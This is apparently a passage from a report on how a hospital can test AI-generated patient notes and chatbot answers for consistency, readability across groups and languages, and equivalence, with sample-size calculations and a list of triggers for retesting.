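The effect of framing is real but small. The baseline is more worrying, since almost a quarter of the pairs disagreed when nothing in the question had changed. Not all of those were contradictions, because a pair with one "higher" and one "uncertain" also counts as a disagreement, and the judge will have made some mistakes. This is one more reason to repeat each test question. The hospital should also include leading versions, such as "My friend said this didn't work. Will it not work for me too?"

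Plain wording did not make the framing effect clearly worse. Agreement fell from 75.5% to 71.9% for plain questions and from 76.1% to 71.5% for technical ones. The estimates rule out a large difference between these two drops, but not one about half the size of the framing effect. This is compatible with MIRA's finding that plainly worded questions got less complete answers, because an answer can give the right conclusion about a treatment and still omit the dose.

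The models in this experiment also received the same trial summaries no matter how the question was worded. A chatbot that searches for its own sources may find worse ones for a patient who doesn't know the medical terms. Yun and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4, with retrieved sources, fully supported its answers to only 30% of questions from the general public but did better with questions from medical experts.

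Framing lowered agreement by 3.0 percentage points for single questions (from 75.4% to 72.4%) and by 7.7 points over four-message conversations (from 78.4% to 70.7%). The gap generally grew with each message, except with GPT-5.1 and one of the medical models.

The length of the conversation may not be the cause, because the user also became more insistent. The user mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials in the second message, asked for confirmation in the third ("that's safe right?"), and in the fourth thanked the model for a recommendation it might not have made. Comparing this with a neutral conversation of the same length would show how much of the effect came from pressure.

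Four messages is also a short conversation for a chatbot, and Yun and colleagues measured only the conclusion of each answer. No one appears to have tested whether reading level, completeness or warmth drifts over a long conversation. The hospital could check by asking the same question at the start of a conversation and again after 10 and 20 messages, in one conversation where the user writes plainly and another where the user writes technically. If the two sets of answers grow less alike over the conversation, the chatbot is adjusting to the user's style, and the hospital can use the fact list from the content check to see whether it is also dropping information.

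Simplification seems to help in several languages. Readers benefited in German, Italian and English, and Korean readers felt that they had. But each study used its own texts and questions, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable across languages. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* compared two languages directly by putting matching English and Chinese questions about a disease of the hip joint to several models. Medical accuracy was similar in both languages. The quality of the information and the usefulness of the next steps varied more, and the language in which a model did better could change with the topic. The safety problems were all minor omissions. The answers were still too hard for most patients, and neither easy wording nor clear next steps reliably indicated that an answer was accurate.

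The hospital therefore has to test each language separately. Accuracy in English is some evidence of accuracy in Chinese, but complete, usable advice in English is weak evidence of the same in Chinese. Reading grade levels don't carry over between languages either, so bilingual clinicians would do better to check the answers in both languages against the same list of required facts.

### When the model changes

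OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-4 that wrote the Turin letters, and Bert and colleagues say that nobody can reproduce the letters exactly anymore. The study still shows that a clearer letter can help readers, but it can't show that today's model would write one from the same prompt. Any hospital that relies on a vendor's model will eventually face the same problem.

A prompt may also work differently on another model. MIRA's instructions made most models' answers more informative but made DeepSeek's less informative. Training may carry over somewhat better to new material, since MedReadCtrl kept its lead on most datasets it hadn't trained on, but that result doesn't show what happens when the underlying model is replaced.

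The hospital should treat its test results as valid only for the combination of model version, prompt, settings and document type that it tested. It should save a record of that combination, along with the test questions and answers. When a new version arrives, the hospital can ask the same questions and compare each new answer with the old one. If the vendor offers dated versions, the hospital can keep using the one it tested while it checks the replacement.

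### An acceptance test

An acceptance test is a check that the notes must pass before patients get them. The hospital might require the average reading levels of notes for older and younger patients to differ by less than 0.5 grades.

A hospital can't show that a model meets its standard just by failing to find a difference between groups. Suppose that grade levels within each group have a standard deviation of 2 and the hospital measures 30 answers per group. The standard error of the difference is 2 × √(2/30) ≈ 0.52 grades. If answers to older patients are a full grade harder, the audit has only about an even chance of finding a significant difference. The other half of the time, it would report "no significant difference" and the hospital would approve a model that fails the hospital's own standard by a wide margin. Testing fewer answers would make this mistake even more likely.

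In an equivalence test, the hospital assumes that the gap is at least 0.5 grades and approves the model only if the data rule this out. It runs two tests, each with a 5% error rate. One must reject the possibility that answers to older patients are at least 0.5 grades harder, and the other that they are at least 0.5 grades easier. Passing both is the same as meeting the paired audit's rule that the 90% interval must lie entirely inside the margin, here −0.5 to 0.5 grades.

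If there is truly no difference, the number of answers needed per group for a 90% chance of passing is

2 × 2² × (1.645 + 1.645)² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 347.

The 2² is the squared standard deviation, and the first 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate. The second 1.645 comes from the 10% chance of wrongly failing a good model, which splits into 5% on each side because the observed difference could be too high or too low. With 347 answers per group, the 90% interval extends about 0.25 grades either way, so the model passes if the observed difference is smaller than 0.25.

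| Answers per group | Observed difference | Ordinary test | 90% interval | Equivalent within 0.5 grades? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.90 | Not significant (*p* = 0.08) | 0.05 to 1.75 | Not shown |
| 347 | 0.15 | Not significant (*p* = 0.32) | −0.10 to 0.40 | Yes |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | Significant (*p* = 0.01) | 0.03 to 0.17 | Yes |

The first model would pass the ordinary test even though its text may be more than a grade and a half harder for one group, while the last model would fail because of a gap too small to matter.

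Assuming a true difference of zero is optimistic. If the real gap is 0.2 grades, which the hospital would readily accept, it is only 0.3 grades below the limit, and the test needs about 760 answers per group for the same 90% chance of passing. The hospital can test far fewer answers by pairing them, sending the same questions with different cues about age. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 2 and the true difference is zero, it needs about 174 pairs.

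The hospital should have a reason for the limit it chooses. In the invented example, each extra grade lowered a reader's understanding by 8 percentage points, so a gap of 0.5 grades would lower it by up to 4 points. Testing a few real notes on readers would give the hospital a better figure.

Two groups can have the same average reading grade even if one gets more of the hardest notes. For example, one group could get grade 6 every time while the other gets anything from grade 3 to grade 9. The hospital can run a second equivalence test on the share of notes above its ceiling. If that share is about 5% in each group, the hospital needs roughly 410 notes per group to show that the shares are within 5 percentage points of each other. It must also check each group's average against the target.

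Missing facts and tone need their own limits. If a model has to pass every test to be approved, the hospital doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, because extra tests make a wrong approval less likely. But they also make a good model more likely to fail. If a model with no gaps has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests, it has only a 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% chance of passing all four. Raising that overall chance to 90% takes about 480 answers per group if every limit is a quarter of a standard deviation, as it is for reading level here.

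An equivalence test of understanding is much more expensive. If about 80% of readers in each group answer a question correctly, showing that the groups are within 5 percentage points requires nearly 1,400 readers per group. Several hospitals could share the cost of testing one or two common notes and rely on cheaper checks in between.

Guo and colleagues examined ten automated scores and found that only QAEval was clearly related to readers' comprehension. QAEval generates questions from a reference text and tests whether a model can answer them from the summary. Scores based on shared wording did not predict comprehension. QAEval's relationship to comprehension was weak, but it favors checking whether a note still answers the patient's likely questions over checking how closely it resembles an approved note.

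### When to test again

The hospital should repeat the acceptance test when any of the following happens:

- The vendor updates or replaces the model, or announces a date for retiring it.
- Someone changes the prompt, the list of plain replacements for medical terms, the sources the model searches or the patient information it receives.
- The hospital adds a language, a clinic or a type of document. In Mainz, simplification raised scores by 27 percentage points for the MRI report and by 10 for the pathology report.
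- A tool that drafted notes for clinicians starts answering patients directly, or a chatbot starts remembering earlier conversations.
- The model judge or the readability software changes. The hospital then has to score its saved answers again too, or a change in the measure will look like a change in the notes.
- Routine samples of real notes move outside the tolerance for any group, or clinicians start correcting one group's drafts more often than another's.
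- Patients in one group start calling back more often to ask what their notes mean, or a patient comes to harm after misreading one.
- Three months pass without any of these, in case something changed that nobody noticed.

Most of these need only the automated checks and a clinician's review of a sample. Recruiting new readers is worthwhile when the hospital adds a language or a very different kind of document, or when a new model explains things differently in the notes even though their scores stay the same. If a new version fails, the hospital can keep using the old one while it is available. After that, the hospital can send a fixed, clinician-approved note in plain language, with the patient's result filled in, until the model passes.
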